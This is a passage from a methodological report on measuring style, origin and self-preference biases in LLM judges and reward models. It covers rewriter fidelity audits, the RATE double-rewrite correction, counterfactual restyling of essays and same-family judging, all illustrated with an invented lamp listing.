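The audit also tested four versions of an open 12-billion-parameter model on passages based on US government publications. Each range in the table runs from the most faithful tool or version to the least faithful.

| Detail | Altered by the commercial tools | Altered by the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and dates | 2–13 of 56 | 5–7 of 247 |
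| Names | 0–8 of 23 | 1–4 of 378 |
| Passages in quotation marks | 11–15 of 15 | 12–14 of 18 |

The open model's instructions were to keep every fact, number, name and quotation. It kept most numbers and names but reworded most of the quotations. The two columns come from different texts, so they don't show that the open model preserves content better than the commercial tools. The quotation counts overstate the problem for the commercial tools, since 9 of the 15 quotations were sample phrases, terms or rhetorical questions, which can be reworded without making a text false.

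The program misses some changes, such as the loss of a word like "nearly", and counts some harmless ones, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years". Only AI systems checked its accuracy, including the one that wrote it.

In the audit, tools that were better at evading detectors tended to keep fewer details (correlation −0.46), but with 11 tools the interval runs from −0.65 to 0.08, so there may be no such link. Even the tools that evaded detectors least altered details in about half of the documents.

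### Corrected errors and clearer wording

A rewritten text may be easier to read even if every fact survives. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), 20 researchers in language technology compared paragraphs from scientific papers with versions that GPT-3.5-turbo had improved. Two researchers judged each of the 200 pairs, rating which version better fitted statements such as "I read this text smoothly and fluently" on a scale from −2 to 2. In this report, positive scores favour the model's version.

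| Quality | Mean preference | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Cohen's d is the average preference divided by how much individual preferences vary. By this measure, readers modestly preferred the model's version for clarity, though they found the human original clearer in many pairs. The difference in trustworthiness could be due to chance.

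The result may not hold for a typical rewrite, because Miletić and Falk picked the pairs by hand from 300 that they had ranked by the difference between the two versions. They also excluded texts with obvious faults. Their prompts came from colleagues who use models to edit their own papers. Some included instructions to improve coherence or readability, so part of the gain comes from following those instructions. Some of the gain may also not reflect better writing, because GPT-3.5-turbo often removed references, and a paragraph without citations reads more smoothly but gives the reader less information.

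The ratings don't separate the effect of clearer wording from that of corrected errors. Saha and colleagues ran 100 human-written reviews through Grammarly, a proofreading tool, and accepted every suggestion. Pangram still classified 89 of them as human, and the other 11 as mixed. Proofreading therefore seems to correct errors while leaving most texts in recognisably human style. A researcher could separate the two effects by adding a proofread copy of the seller's listing to the four cells. Comparing the judge's ratings of the proofread copy and the original would show how much, if at all, the typing errors lowered the rating, and comparing the proofread copy with the HM listing would show what else the rewriter contributed.

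### Changes of emphasis in essays

Models change a text much more than a proofreader would, even when asked only to proofread. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to grammar correction only. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

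One student argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", and that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. In Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, which reverses the comparison. The edit keeps the conclusion that America isn't ready, but drops the student's "perhaps" and adds that this is only until the cars can be introduced efficiently.

Other edits mostly change what a reader notices. When the researchers asked for only the necessary corrections, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. Cutting pronouns removed much of the students' personal voice. In general revisions, words with positive associations became 37% to 54% more frequent, and words with negative associations also increased. The students changed their emotional vocabulary by less than about 5%.

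The expert's comments may explain some of this, since they covered the argument as well as the language. But they can't explain all of it, because the students had the same comments and changed much less, and the models' emotional wording shifted further without the comments.

Abdulhai and colleagues base their broader claim about meaning on embeddings. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved further and in a common direction. This shows that the models changed the essays in similar ways. But embeddings also reflect vocabulary and tone, which both changed a great deal, so the map doesn't show how much of the change was in meaning. Examples such as the reversed comparison are better evidence of changes in meaning.

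The paper's headline figure is a 68.9% rise in essays that take a neutral position. It comes from a separate experiment and provides little evidence about rewriting. In that experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a model. The rise is among those who chose to let the model write much of their essay.

### When content gives the author away

Even if a rewriter avoids all these faults and puts the seller's listing into model style with every claim intact, the listing still mentions two years on a workbench. A judge might infer from that detail that a person who owns the lamp wrote it. Rewrites that preserve content more faithfully keep more of these clues about the author.

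In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with material that has no prose style of its own. They gave ten models the same 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and asked each model 30 times to select the 20 most useful for a story. The models didn't write stories or reword the sentences, so they differed only in what they selected.

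A simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, based on the five most similar selections, compared with 10% for guessing. If models' choices among 200 ready-made sentences are this distinctive, their free choices of what to say about a lamp could easily be as well.

It doesn't follow that judges use the clue. The same ten models scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, without labels, for qualities such as originality and coherence. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than other models' selections, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi K2.6's selections highly too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave its own 0.90 points less. To separate self-preference from the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judge, Chae and colleagues fitted this model:

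score = β₀ + β_S × (1 if the judge made the selection, otherwise 0) + judge + selector + selection

The last three terms account for how strict each judge is, how well each model selects, and whether a particular selection is unusually good or bad. β_S is the remaining self-preference, which was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 after the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores.

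This result is somewhat suspect because it depends on excluding two judges. A second analysis kept all ten, let self-preference differ between judges, and again found no significant average self-preference. However, the judges differed widely, so some may favour their own selections while others mark them down. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt a general self-preference based on content, but less reason to conclude that any particular judge has none.

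Labels had a much more consistent effect. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with another model's selection that it had scored almost equally. Each judge had made only 30 selections, so some appeared in more than one pair. The researchers presented every selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, whoever had made them. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of them gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's.

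The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points in this experiment. This doesn't show that judges ignore origin, because the judge had already scored the selections in each pair alike, and matching them this way removed most of any effect the source might have.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled test with 90 research proposals after Claude Haiku 4.5 had rewritten them all in one style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. A belief about authorship can therefore affect a judge's scores even after rewriting has removed the original style. Without labels, the judge would have to infer authorship, most likely from the remaining content.

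All the selections came from models, so the study doesn't show whether a judge would recognise a person by the content. A researcher can test this by reducing each listing to a plain list of claims and asking a separate model or reader to guess who wrote the original. If the guesses are much better than chance, some of the origin effect may come from the judge guessing the author.

### Checking a rewrite

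The same lists of claims can be used to check content. A person, or a model other than the rewriter, lists what each text claims, including every number, name and expression of doubt. The checker then looks for each of the source's claims in the rewrite to find losses, and for each of the rewrite's claims in the source to find additions. Earlier, a polished version of the seller's listing ended with "Mine has served reliably on my workbench for two years." That version keeps every claim in the seller's listing, so only the check for additions would catch the problem, which is the added word "reliably". The question about peer reviews in Saha and colleagues' study finds only additions, and the program in *Humanized but Still True?* finds only losses.

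An entailment test can do part of this work automatically. One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Some models are built to classify whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Two statements with the same content entail each other, so the researcher runs the test in both directions. If a rewriter changes "the drug may cause headaches" to "the drug causes headaches", the rewrite entails the original but the original doesn't entail the rewrite, so a two-way test should catch the missing "may".

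These models make mistakes, especially with long texts, so testing matched claims is safer than testing whole documents. Belem and colleagues used a similar approach for abstracts and medical reports. A model matched each claim with its counterpart, then compared how certain the two were. To check the method for medical reports, they ran it on 160 pairs of texts in which they had deliberately kept, raised or lowered the certainty. A researcher could do the same with lamp listings by adding a wrong measurement or an extra promise to some of them and counting how many of these changes the test finds.

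High embedding similarity is a poor substitute for these checks because a text's embedding depends largely on its subject and general vocabulary. "Fits desks up to 5 cm thick, no bulb in the box" and "fits desks up to 15 cm thick, bulb in the box" would probably have very similar embeddings, even though the differences would matter to someone buying a lamp. Low similarity can point to a rewrite that has gone badly wrong, but it may also flag a faithful rewrite with very different vocabulary.

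Length needs its own check, because longer texts have more room for added claims and judges may favour them simply for being longer. Saha and colleagues discarded polished reviews more than 1.25 times as long as the originals. This doesn't catch texts that shrank, so it would be sensible to add a lower limit, perhaps 0.8 times the original length. The prompt should also state the original's length, since a generous limit can lead to padding.

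Finally, people who don't know the origin of the texts or the purpose of the experiment should rate their quality. Asking separately about errors, clarity and usefulness to a buyer helps, since these call for different remedies. Several people should rate each text, because people agreed only weakly about certainty. The judge's own scores can't replace these ratings. Matching texts that the judge already scores equally, as Chae and colleagues did, makes sense for testing labels, but in the four-cell design it would remove the preference the experiment is meant to measure.

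### Discarding failed pairs

Some rewrites will fail these checks, and discarding them would not remove listings at random. A listing full of jokes, hedges and odd details is more likely to fail than a plain one with two measurements, because it gives the rewriter more to get wrong.

Suppose the true style effect is 0.10 for 100 plain listings and 0.30 for 100 unusual ones, so the average is 0.20. If 10 plain and 50 unusual listings fail the checks, the average over the remaining 140 is 0.17. That estimate is too low for listings in general, even if every remaining pair is faultless.

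Asking the rewriter to try again until the text passes a content check keeps more listings but introduces another bias. Rewrites that change very little pass most easily, so repeated attempts tend to select texts that only partly adopt the new style. Researchers therefore need to repeat the style checks on the texts that pass.

It is best to fix the rules for discarding rewrites before seeing any of the judge's choices, and to drop a product from all four cells when one of its listings fails, so that every cell contains the same products. Researchers should also report how many rewrites failed in each direction and give the results with and without them. Tsirtsis and colleagues left out rewritten posts that had switched sides, reasoning that no user would publish them, and found similar results when they included those posts. Discarding the posts is therefore unlikely to have created the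 bias they report.

### Whether to adjust for clarity

Discarding rewrites can't remove a difference in quality that affects nearly all of them. If readers find the model-style listings slightly clearer on average, a researcher might want to compare only listings that are equally clear, or correct for clarity statistically. Whether to do so depends on what the experiment is for.

Suppose model style raises the rate at which the judge recommends the lamp by 0.20, and 0.08 of this comes from clearer sentences. Holding clarity constant would give a style effect of 0.12. A seller deciding whether to have a listing rewritten needs the 0.20 figure, because the clearer sentences come with the style. Someone who suspects that the judge unjustifiably favors model prose may be more interested in the 0.12, since preferring a clear listing is reasonable.

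The wording and sentence structure that make a sentence clear are part of its style, though, so the 0.12 is not the true effect of style. Typing errors are different because a proofreader can correct them in all four listings without changing the style much.

The clarity ratings may also be unreliable. Raters used to polished prose may call it clear because it is familiar, and adjusting for their ratings would then hide a taste they share with the judge. Raters tired of model prose could underrate its clarity, which would cause the opposite error. In interviews after Miletić and Falk's reading study, participants were generally negative about model writing, although the ratings as a whole favoured it. Researchers who adjust for clarity should therefore also publish the unadjusted figure and say who the raters were.

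## Correcting for imperfect rewrites

Content checks can remove the worst rewrites, but they can't remove a change that the rewriter makes to almost every text, such as tidying the punctuation. The equal-pass controls described earlier deal with such changes by putting every text through the rewriter. *RATE*, by Reber and colleagues, applies the same idea to one text at a time by rewriting it twice, and proves when the correction works.

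Reber and colleagues developed the method to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Developers use these scores in training as a stand-in for human preferences, so they need to know what affects the scores. A reward model that scores long answers highly may be rewarding length, or the long answers may be more helpful. Having GPT-4o lengthen or shorten each answer would distinguish between these explanations if only the length changed, but GPT-4o makes other changes too. When it shortened a film review, for example, it also removed some stray HTML tags.

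### One rewrite or two

Let J(x) be the judge's score for a text x. For a text that starts in human style, such as the seller's lamp listing, there are two ways to estimate the effect of model style:

Single-rewrite estimate = J(toModel(x)) − J(x)

Double-rewrite estimate = J(toModel(x)) − J(toHuman(toModel(x)))

The second formula replaces the original with its round trip, the listing after a rewriter has put it into model style and back. For a text that starts in model style, the estimates are:

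Single-rewrite estimate = J(x) − J(toHuman(x))

Double-rewrite estimate = J(toModel(toHuman(x))) − J(toHuman(x))

RATE uses the double-rewrite estimates. Averaging them over the texts that started in human style gives the effect for those texts, and a separate average over the other texts gives the effect for them. Reber and colleagues warn that the two averages can differ a lot, so a researcher has to decide which one answers the question.

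### What the proof needs

The proof divides a text's properties into three groups. W is the property under study, here style. Z covers what the rewriter doesn't change, such as the subject and the language. ξ covers whatever else the rewriter may change, such as spelling or punctuation.

One assumption is that the incidental properties add to the score without interacting with the rest:

J = A(W, Z) + B(ξ)

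The other is that each rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from the rewriter's own habits, and that these habits are the same in both directions. The two rewrites of the seller's listing then score A(model, Z) + B(ξ₁) and A(human, Z) + B(ξ₂). Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the B terms cancel on average, leaving only the effect of style. They don't cancel in the single-rewrite estimate, because one of them comes from the seller's own spelling and punctuation.

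According to the theorem, if both assumptions hold, the double-rewrite estimate has no systematic error, and its random error halves with four times as many texts. The theorem also requires a random sample containing texts of both kinds, and scores that can't be infinitely large.

The assumption about habits implies that one pass replaces all the writer's incidental habits, and that a second pass makes no further difference on average. This is reasonable for typing errors, which a rewriter can correct only once, but it fails for the radiology sentences that Belem and colleagues paraphrased repeatedly. The certainty of the claims in those sentences kept changing after the first pass.

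### Typing errors, length and real reward models

The typo experiment used film reviews and tested whether beginning with a vowel affects a review's score, which it should barely do. In the published samples, the reviews that begin with a vowel also contain scrambled letters. One that starts "Imagine that you aer asked" scored 0.064. GPT-4o changed the first word to "Picture" and corrected the spelling, and the score rose to 0.096. When the review was rewritten again to begin with a vowel, "Imagine" returned but the errors didn't, and the score was 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives an estimate that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 0.032 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an estimate of 0.001.

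Only three of the ten samples start with a vowel. In two of those, GPT-4o fixed the spelling but left a vowel at the start, so they provide no evidence about vowels. The score still rose by 0.030 in one of the two.

The length experiment replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a text is. Length should hardly affect such a score. Reber and colleagues drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were more and more closely linked, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. Comparing the scores of long and short reviews without rewriting them falsely showed a large length effect, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero across all the samples.

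This experiment mainly shows that rewriting is better than not rewriting. A similar experiment, on how helpfulness affects the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM, gives a little more evidence about the second rewrite. As the researchers strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity in the sampled answers, the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed fairly steady, but the double-rewrite estimate varied less.

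With real reward models, using one rewrite gave substantially different results from using two for several properties and datasets. To give an idea of how this happens, the table shows averages calculated from the published ArmoRM scores for eight randomly chosen answers from the study, all from a collection of Reddit explanations.

| Starting text | Original | Rewritten to the other length | Rewritten back | Effect of length, single | Effect of length, double |
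|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| 4 long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

The short answers improved when GPT-4o lengthened them and kept most of that improvement when it shortened them again, so most of it came from something other than length. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but the methods also give very different results on the full dataset.

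RATE also showed that comparing long and short answers without rewriting had overstated the length bias of FsfairX, a widely used reward model. It found that OffsetBias, a later model developed to fix FsfairX's faults, no longer favoured length but had started to penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

The method also works for judges that choose between two texts, since the researcher can show them both rewrites. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with answers by GPT-4o. For each of five features, including length, jargon and flattery, a model exaggerated the feature in 100 answers and then rewrote the results without it. Three people also judged each pair. The model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about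 half. Because GPT-4o wrote all the original answers, the study measures preferences for particular features within text that originally came from a model.

### The seller's listing, there and back

For the four-cell design, a researcher would have the rewriter put the seller's listing into model style, as for the HM cell, and then back into human style. The result, called HMH, might be: "Solid, compact clamp lamp. Fits desks up to 5 cm thick, bends to any angle. Bulb not included, sorry. I've had mine on a workbench for two years." Putting the model's listing into human style and then back into model style gives MHM.

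The scores below are invented and follow the earlier example, in which model style adds 0.20, model origin adds 0.05, and passing through the rewriter adds 0.04. As RATE's assumptions require, the effect of the second pass replaces that of the first rather than adding to it.

| Text | What the rewriter did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HH | Nothing | 0.40 |
| HM | Put HH into model style | 0.64 |
| HMH | Put HM back into human style | 0.44 |
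| MM | Nothing | 0.65 |
| MH | Put MM into human style | 0.49 |
| MHM | Put MH back into model style | 0.69 |

The single-rewrite estimates are the same as in that example, 0.24 for the seller's listing and 0.16 for the model's. The double-rewrite estimates are 0.64 − 0.44 and 0.69 − 0.49, both of which equal the correct 0.20. If the rewriting effect built up with each pass, HMH would score 0.48 and the double-rewrite estimate for the seller's listing would fall to 0.16.

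HM and HMH both start from the seller's text, so subtracting one from the other removes the seller's contribution and leaves the style effect for human-origin text. This difference doesn't show whether the judge would prefer a listing drafted by a model, and the first three rows of the table alone give no information about the origin effect.

Measuring the effect of origin requires both halves of the table. MHM and HM have the same final style, as do MH and HMH, and all four have been through the rewriter. Comparing the texts in either pair gives 0.05, which, as before, includes every difference in content between the two first drafts.

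### When the side effect is the style itself

RATE's proof treats the rewriter's habits as a nuisance separate from the property under study. Reber and colleagues say the wording and grammar of GPT-4o's rewrites come from a "GPT-like" distribution. This does no harm in a study of length, because short and long versions are equally GPT-like. But in the four-cell design, being GPT-like is the property under study, so a rewriter can't set the style to human while leaving its own habits in the text.

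In one of the Reddit samples, a user asks when the reader last compared "an Orc IRL to WoW". After GPT-4o lengthened the question and shortened it again, the wording became "real-life Orc" and "World of Warcraft". The round-trip version is short again, as it should be, but it has lost the abbreviations that made it sound like a Reddit user. HMH could easily lose the seller's manner in the same way.

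In *Small Is Enough*, the judges' ratings put the rewrites 45% of the way back from paraphrase to original, which gives a rough idea of how much model style can remain after a round trip. If the lamp listing also came only 45% of the way back, HMH would keep 55% of the 0.20 that model style adds and would score 0.55 instead of 0.44. The double-rewrite estimate would then be 0.09, much further from the true 0.20 than the single-rewrite estimate of 0.24, so the correction would make the estimate worse.

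The 0.09 is a valid measure of the judge's preference for model style over the same model's imitation of human style. That may be useful to a seller who is choosing between two settings of a writing tool, but it doesn't show how the judge would treat a listing that no model has written or edited.

The rewriter's side effects may also depend on the direction of the rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tested rewrites that add or remove a text feature, and had two models rate the rewrites' quality from 1 to 10.

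| Rating model | Plain request: add | Plain request: remove | Guided request: add | Guided request: remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Given a plain request, the rewriter was noticeably worse at removing a feature than at adding one. The study's own method, which guides the rewriter with evidence, nearly eliminated this difference. The study rated the rewrites rather than their effect on a judge, so it doesn't show how large the resulting error would be. But the same problem could affect the lamp example, where the return leg removes model style. If that leg left the listing slightly garbled and lowered its score by 0.03, the double estimate would be 0.23.

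A rewriter can also change too much. Reber and colleagues found that when a text has no clear value of the property, GPT-4o may invent one. In one round trip, it rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative. The phrase "always the same size" became "annoyingly the same size" because the instructions required the final version to be negative. Similarly, a listing that gives only measurements has no strongly human style to restore, so a rewriter might add slang the seller never used.

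Additivity is also doubtful, because a judge might overlook a typing error in a chatty listing but lower a polished listing's score for the same error. If so, the double-rewrite estimate, which comes from two texts without typing errors, would describe the effect of style on clean listings and could be wrong for the listings sellers actually write.

The double-rewrite estimate cancels out some losses that the single-rewrite estimate would count as effects of style. If the first pass drops the workbench, the second pass can't restore it, so both HM and HMH lack it and its loss doesn't affect their difference. However, this only helps when the lost material is separate from the property under study. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a helpful summary about treatments for anxiety less helpful, and got "There are pills and talking." When asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o requested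 more details. The original, the first rewrite and the second rewrite scored 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040, so the double-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness was slightly negative, at −0.007.

### What the gap between original and round trip reveals

The round trip also provides a check on the rewriting. HH and HMH should have the same origin, style and content, so if the judge scores them differently, the rewriting has changed something that affects the judge's scores. In the invented scores, the gap is 0.04. In the study's data on length, the scores of originals and round trips overlapped heavily, but their averages differed enough to change the estimates a great deal. Researchers should therefore compare the averages even when the distributions look similar.

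Researchers can't tell the cause of the gap from its size. HMH might score 0.04 higher than HH because the rewriter corrected the punctuation, because some model style remained, or because the listing now offers more. RATE corrects properly for the first cause but makes the estimate worse if the gap comes from the second. To tell the causes apart, the researcher has to run the style and content checks on the round trip, for instance by testing whether a detector can distinguish HMH listings from untouched human ones.

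A gap of zero isn't proof of a good rewrite either. Corrected punctuation may have helped the listing as much as losing the workbench hurt it. A worse problem is that the second rewrite can undo a fault introduced by the first. Suppose the rewriter moves the mention of the missing bulb to the end of the listing whenever it writes in model style, and back to the middle whenever it writes in human style. HH and HMH then match, but the comparison between HM and HMH includes the effect of making the missing bulb harder to notice. The round trip can't reveal side effects that depend on the direction of rewriting, which are the kind RATE's second assumption rules out.

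An average of zero can also hide gains on some listings and losses on others. These errors cancel in an average style effect, but not in methods that use squared differences. *VoirDire* (2026) uses such a method to find which irrelevant features sway a judge, based on pairs of rewrites. It derives a limit on the resulting error, which grows with how often and how badly the rewrites go wrong.

### Student essays at six levels of polish

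RATE requires a convincing version of each text in each of two styles. Another approach is to rewrite texts from both groups in the same set of styles, which can be any styles, and measure how much of the gap between the groups remains.

Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, used this approach to study why poorer students get lower marks for writing. They used 20,759 persuasive essays by American school students that trained raters had scored from 1 to 6. Students eligible for federal assistance scored 0.67 points lower on average than the others. They had GPT-4o rewrite every essay at six levels of writing quality, from error-ridden to highly polished, and instructed it to keep every argument and example.

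People had scored only the originals, so Kunievsky and Pertusi trained models to predict those scores and used the models to score the rewrites. They trained a separate model on each group's essays, in case raters had judged the groups by different standards. The models accounted for about three quarters of the variation in human scores.

The method assumes that content and style add up to the score, that the rewrites preserve content, and that rewriting to a given level shifts every essay's style score by the same amount apart from random noise. For version k of essay i:

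score(i, k) = content(i) + shift(k) + noise

Averaging an essay's six rewrites leaves its content plus the average shift, which is the same for everyone. The gap between the groups therefore splits as follows:

Content gap = difference between the groups in the average score of the rewrites

Style gap = difference between the groups in (original score − average score of its rewrites)

The total gap in predicted scores was 0.663 points. Content accounted for 0.456 of it (69%) and style for 0.173 (26%). The remaining 0.034 (5%) came from the two scoring models giving different scores to the same essays by poorer students.

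The assumption about equal shifts has a consequence that one can test. If going from level 2 to level 5 adds the same amount to every essay, it should raise the average of both groups equally:

(level 5 − level 2, better-off students) − (level 5 − level 2, poorer students) ≈ 0

Kunievsky and Pertusi calculated this for every pair of levels. The rewrites moved average scores by a few tenths of a point to well over a point, while the differences between the groups were about ten times smaller. Only comparisons with the lowest level were slightly off, and leaving that level out changed little. The content share ranged from 67% to 76% across four alternative versions of the analysis.

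This is good evidence that the levels affect both groups alike, but the test only compares rewrites with one another, so it would miss anything that all six rewrites of an essay have in common. Suppose GPT-4o keeps a fifth of the difference in style between the groups at every level. The test would still give zero, but the leftover style would count as content. Correcting for it would raise the style share from 26% to 33% and lower the content share to 62%. If GPT-4o instead made muddled arguments easier to follow at every level, and poorer students' essays had more of them, the style share would be too high and the content share too low.

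The evidence that the rewrites preserved content is weak. GPT-4o checked its own rewrites and rejected between 0.2% and 4% at each level. In a published example, a student mentions the view that teachers should design summer projects so that students can learn. The most polished version calls this a "structured opportunity", which is a slightly better argument than the student gave. The scoring models also learned from real essays, which rarely make a strong argument in broken English, so their predictions for such rewrites are partly guesswork.

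Kunievsky and Pertusi also offer a simpler version that does not assume additivity or equal shifts. GPT-4o rewrites every essay with no instruction about level, and whatever gap remains counts as content. By this measure, content accounts for 78% and style for 17%. The calculation is always arithmetically valid, but "content" now means only what this rewriter leaves in place. In practical terms, it directly measures how much of the gap would remain if every student had a model polish the essay first.

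### A common style for both listings

The same calculation works with human and model origin in place of the two groups of students. The researcher has one rewriter put both lamp listings into several styles, such as plain, formal and chatty, and averages the judge's scores for each listing's rewrites. Suppose the seller's rewrites average 0.54 and the model's 0.59 (again invented). The difference of 0.05 estimates the origin effect, and the researcher attributes the remaining 0.20 of the 0.25 gap between the untouched listings to style.

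The common styles only have to be equally complete for both origins, and none has to pass for human. This is easier to achieve than a faithful MH cell, and researchers can check it by testing whether moving from plain to chatty changes both listings' scores by the same amount, and whether a classifier can still identify from the style which listing a rewrite came from.

The method's weakness is that it attributes any leftover effect to style. If the rewriter corrects typing errors in the seller's listing, the harm they did to the listing's chances is counted in the style share. The judge also never sees the same listing in both human and model style, so the method can't confirm that changing the style would change the judge's choice.

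RATE does provide that comparison, so it makes sense to run both. The two estimates come from separate comparisons, so they don't have to add up to the gap between the untouched listings. If the round trip keeps 55% of the model style, RATE gives a style effect of 0.09. Adding the origin effect of 0.05 from the common styles makes 0.14, which is 0.11 short of the observed 0.25. A shortfall that large would suggest that the round-trip text still reads like a model's work, or that the seller's original contains errors that neither estimate counts. A proofread copy of the listing would help to decide between them.

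## Choosing the model that does the rewriting

If the same model rewrites and judges, it may favour its own wording, and neither the round trip nor the common styles correct for this. The lamp experiment also needs a generator to write the model's listing. One good model could generate, rewrite and judge cheaply, but the results would be hard to interpret.

### When one model does two jobs

Suppose again that the true style effect is 0.20 and the true origin effect is 0.05. The judge also adds 0.08 to any listing that it wrote in model style, but not to one it wrote in human style. HM gets this bonus if the judge did the rewriting, and MM gets it if the judge generated the model's listing. The numbers are invented.

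| Who does what | Cells with the bonus | Style estimate | Origin estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated models | None | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Judge also rewrites | HM | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Judge also generates | MM | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| One model does everything | HM and MM | 0.28 | 0.05 |

When the judge also does the rewriting, its preference for its own wording looks like a general preference for model style. The error is half the bonus, because HM appears in only one of the two style comparisons. If the judge preferred its own wording just as much in human style, MH would also gain 0.08, and the two bonuses would cancel like any other rewriting effect.

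The judge's own wording may not help a text at all. When Mahbub and Feng had judges paraphrase competitors' answers, the paraphrased answers did worse than the originals.

Having the generator rewrite its own listing creates a different problem. The listing already consists of phrases that this model tends to produce, so when rewriting it in human style, the model may keep many of them or use close variants. It replaces more of the seller's phrases because they are less typical of its output. This argument is based on how models choose words, but it fits the *ARB* benchmark, where small models changed human texts much more than their own. If HM reached model style but MH covered only half the distance to human style, the estimates would be 0.15 for style and 0.10 for origin.

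### Do models prefer their own descriptions?

The size of these errors depends on how much a judge favours its own text. In the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, the same five models wrote the descriptions and judged them, so the results form a 5 × 5 table for each kind of item. Żatuchin rebuilt the three tables from 21,828 valid choices and fitted this formula to each:

y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + γ[i = j] + noise

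Here y(i, j) is the share of choices in which judge j preferred generator i's text to the human one, and μ is the overall average. The term a(i) is how much the judges as a group like generator i's text, and b(j) is how much judge j likes model text in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the own-model premium. In a complete table, γ is the average of the five cells where a model judged itself, minus the average of the other 20.

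| Items | Own text | Other models' text | Premium γ | p | Smallest detectable premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | 0.013 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 0.74 | 0.046 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.054 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
| All three | | | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

Żatuchin calculated p by reassigning which judge counted as each generator's "own" in all 120 possible ways. For the three tables together, 17 of the 120 arrangements gave a premium at least as large as the real one. The last column gives the premium that this test would detect 80% of the time. The 95% interval for the pooled premium runs from −0.008 to 0.046, so the data make a large premium unlikely but can't distinguish a small one from zero.

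The cells vary about four times as much as their numbers of choices would predict, and some are unstable. In three runs of the same test, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. A regression that treats every choice as independent does not account for this extra variation and gives a very different answer. It finds a pooled premium with a z-score of 3.9, which looks conclusive.

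Position bias can also distort a single cell. In the 27 runs with suitable records, judges picked the first text between 11% and 92% of the time, and the order decided a median of 40% of items. Removing those items changed one cell by 42 percentage points. The order decided 72% of items when Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, but 26% when it judged other models' descriptions. As a result, Llama seemed to favour its own text 19.5 points less than other models' text. Among items where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own text 1.9 points more.

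Llama's case seems to be an exception. Across the four table rows that allow this comparison, the order of the texts decided 42% of items when models judged their own text and 41% when they didn't. Position bias therefore probably didn't hide a self-preference, although four rows are limited evidence.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. He discloses that the question is relevant to his business, since if all models favored the same kind of text, one text would work for every system. The age of the five models is a more serious limitation than his commercial interest, because anyone can check the analysis against the public counts.

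He also applied the test to a four-model table that Tan and colleagues published in 2024 and found a premium of 0.148. Those models were answering questions from two passages, one retrieved and one model-written. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would already give, so the model may prefer the passage for its answer. In the four-cell design, this preference would remain after restyling and add to the origin effect.

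### Models from the same family

Using a different model as the judge may not be enough if it comes from the same family (a series of related models from one developer). *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families on 194 prompts. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, but no judge evaluated its own output. The table shows the average percentage support for each family's answers. When a judge's choice changed with the order, each side got half a point.

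| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from that family | Judges from the other three | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |

Measuring whether judges favor their own model family requires comparing different judges on the same answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes Qwen seem strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), largely because Qwen's answers were popular with every judge and Yi's weren't.

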